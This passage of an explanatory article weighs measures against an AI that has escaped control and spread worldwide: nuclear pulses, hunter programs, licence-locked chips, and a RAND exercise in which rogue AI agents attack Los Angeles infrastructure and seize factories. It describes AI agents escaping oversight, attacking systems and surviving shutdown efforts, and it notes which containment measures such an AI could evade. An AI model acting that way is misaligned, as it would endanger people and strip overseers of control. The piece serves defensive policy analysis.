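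A field that strong covers only a small part of the area below the explosion. Vermeer estimates that each detonation would produce at least three-quarters of the peak strength over about 100,000 square kilometres of ground. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. They could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between explosions, and nobody knows how long.

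The pulse might also fail to disable the most important targets. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may have similar protection. Power lines are more exposed, so the attack could cripple the electricity supply while leaving some of the AI's hardware intact. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be viable.

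His third option is to send other programs after the AI. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would spread to the same computers and use up their processing power. The other would hunt down the AI's copies and delete them. These hunters would need to be as skilled at breaking into computers as the AI they were chasing. They might also need as much independence, in which case their owners could lose control of them too. The hunters would have the advantage in hardware, because their owners could give them whole data centres, while the escaped AI would have to steal its computing power.

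Welchia, a worm that appeared in August 2003, was a crude example of a program that hunts another. It spread through the same Windows flaw as the Blaster worm, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its search for more computers created so much traffic that it disrupted many networks, including the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Blaster was a simple, fixed program, and an AI that could rewrite itself or attack the programs hunting it would be much harder to remove.

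Vermeer judges hunter programs more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. He concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable against an AI that has spread around the world, so preventing this situation is essential. He deliberately left local measures and action agreed in advance with other countries out of his analysis. His conclusion also applies to an extreme opponent that can survive without people to maintain its machines. A copy that needs a rented server and a working payment card has far more weak points.

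### States acting together

By preparing together, several countries could take measures that none of them could improvise alone. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid licence. A chip would stop when its licence expired, even if the pursuers didn't know who was using it or where. According to Axios, the centre says that existing versions of the technology would need better protection against tampering, and that countries would have to make sure every cutting-edge chip had the technology.

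Chips already in use would keep working without a licence, so the method could take years to take effect. Refusing to renew licences everywhere would also shut down honest users. Whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's AI industry, so rival states would be reluctant to buy such chips unless they shared control.

A RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) showed that cooperation in a crisis also depends on attribution. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and allowed for 10 to 16 players, who played senior American officials advising the president.

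In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. If it was China, the players regarded it as an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. The players wanted a broad coalition that included China if it was terrorists, and to work with China immediately to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI. The responses to China and to a rogue AI conflict, because a government cannot easily mobilise against a country while asking for its urgent help.

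The second half was set a week later. The players learned that AI agents beyond anyone's control had carried out the attack, spread around the world and were taking over factories. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. The real attribution in July 2026 took nine days, longer than the fictional one, although neither company was trying to hide the culprit.

### How much an exercise can prove

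The exercise was good at revealing gaps. Players wanted to unplug the most vulnerable infrastructure but did not know which systems those were, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also doubted that the government could shut down particular robots or vehicles without help from the manufacturers, some of them abroad. Officials who learn this from a two-hour game can start compiling contacts at those companies the next day.

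The game is weaker evidence about which problem matters most. The designers withheld the attacker's identity in the first half, so it is not surprising that players in all four runs asked for better attribution. They also decided in advance how far the agents would spread. The same analysts ran the sessions, took notes and picked out the main issues. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. One session had only one official. Ministers with real responsibilities might choose differently, and so might officials in Beijing, who had no part in the game.

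The more basic objection is that such scenarios assume abilities nobody has seen. Smith and colleagues write that artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people at every intellectual task, "remains hypothetical". They set their story in late 2025 and early 2026, which passed without any such attack. By July 2026 agents had broken into a company and worked together in their hundreds, which makes those parts of the story less far-fetched. But nobody has seen agents seize factories or survive a determined effort to shut them down, and a scenario that assumes these abilities is not evidence that they will appear.

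Planners can act before settling that question. The players looked for measures that would be right whoever the attacker was, and named stronger defences for critical infrastructure and military systems, and the isolation of data centres that might be compromised. Both would also help against human hackers. Licensed chips and plans to disconnect a continent are much more expensive and do far more harm if used by mistake, so the case for them depends much more on how likely a full escape is.
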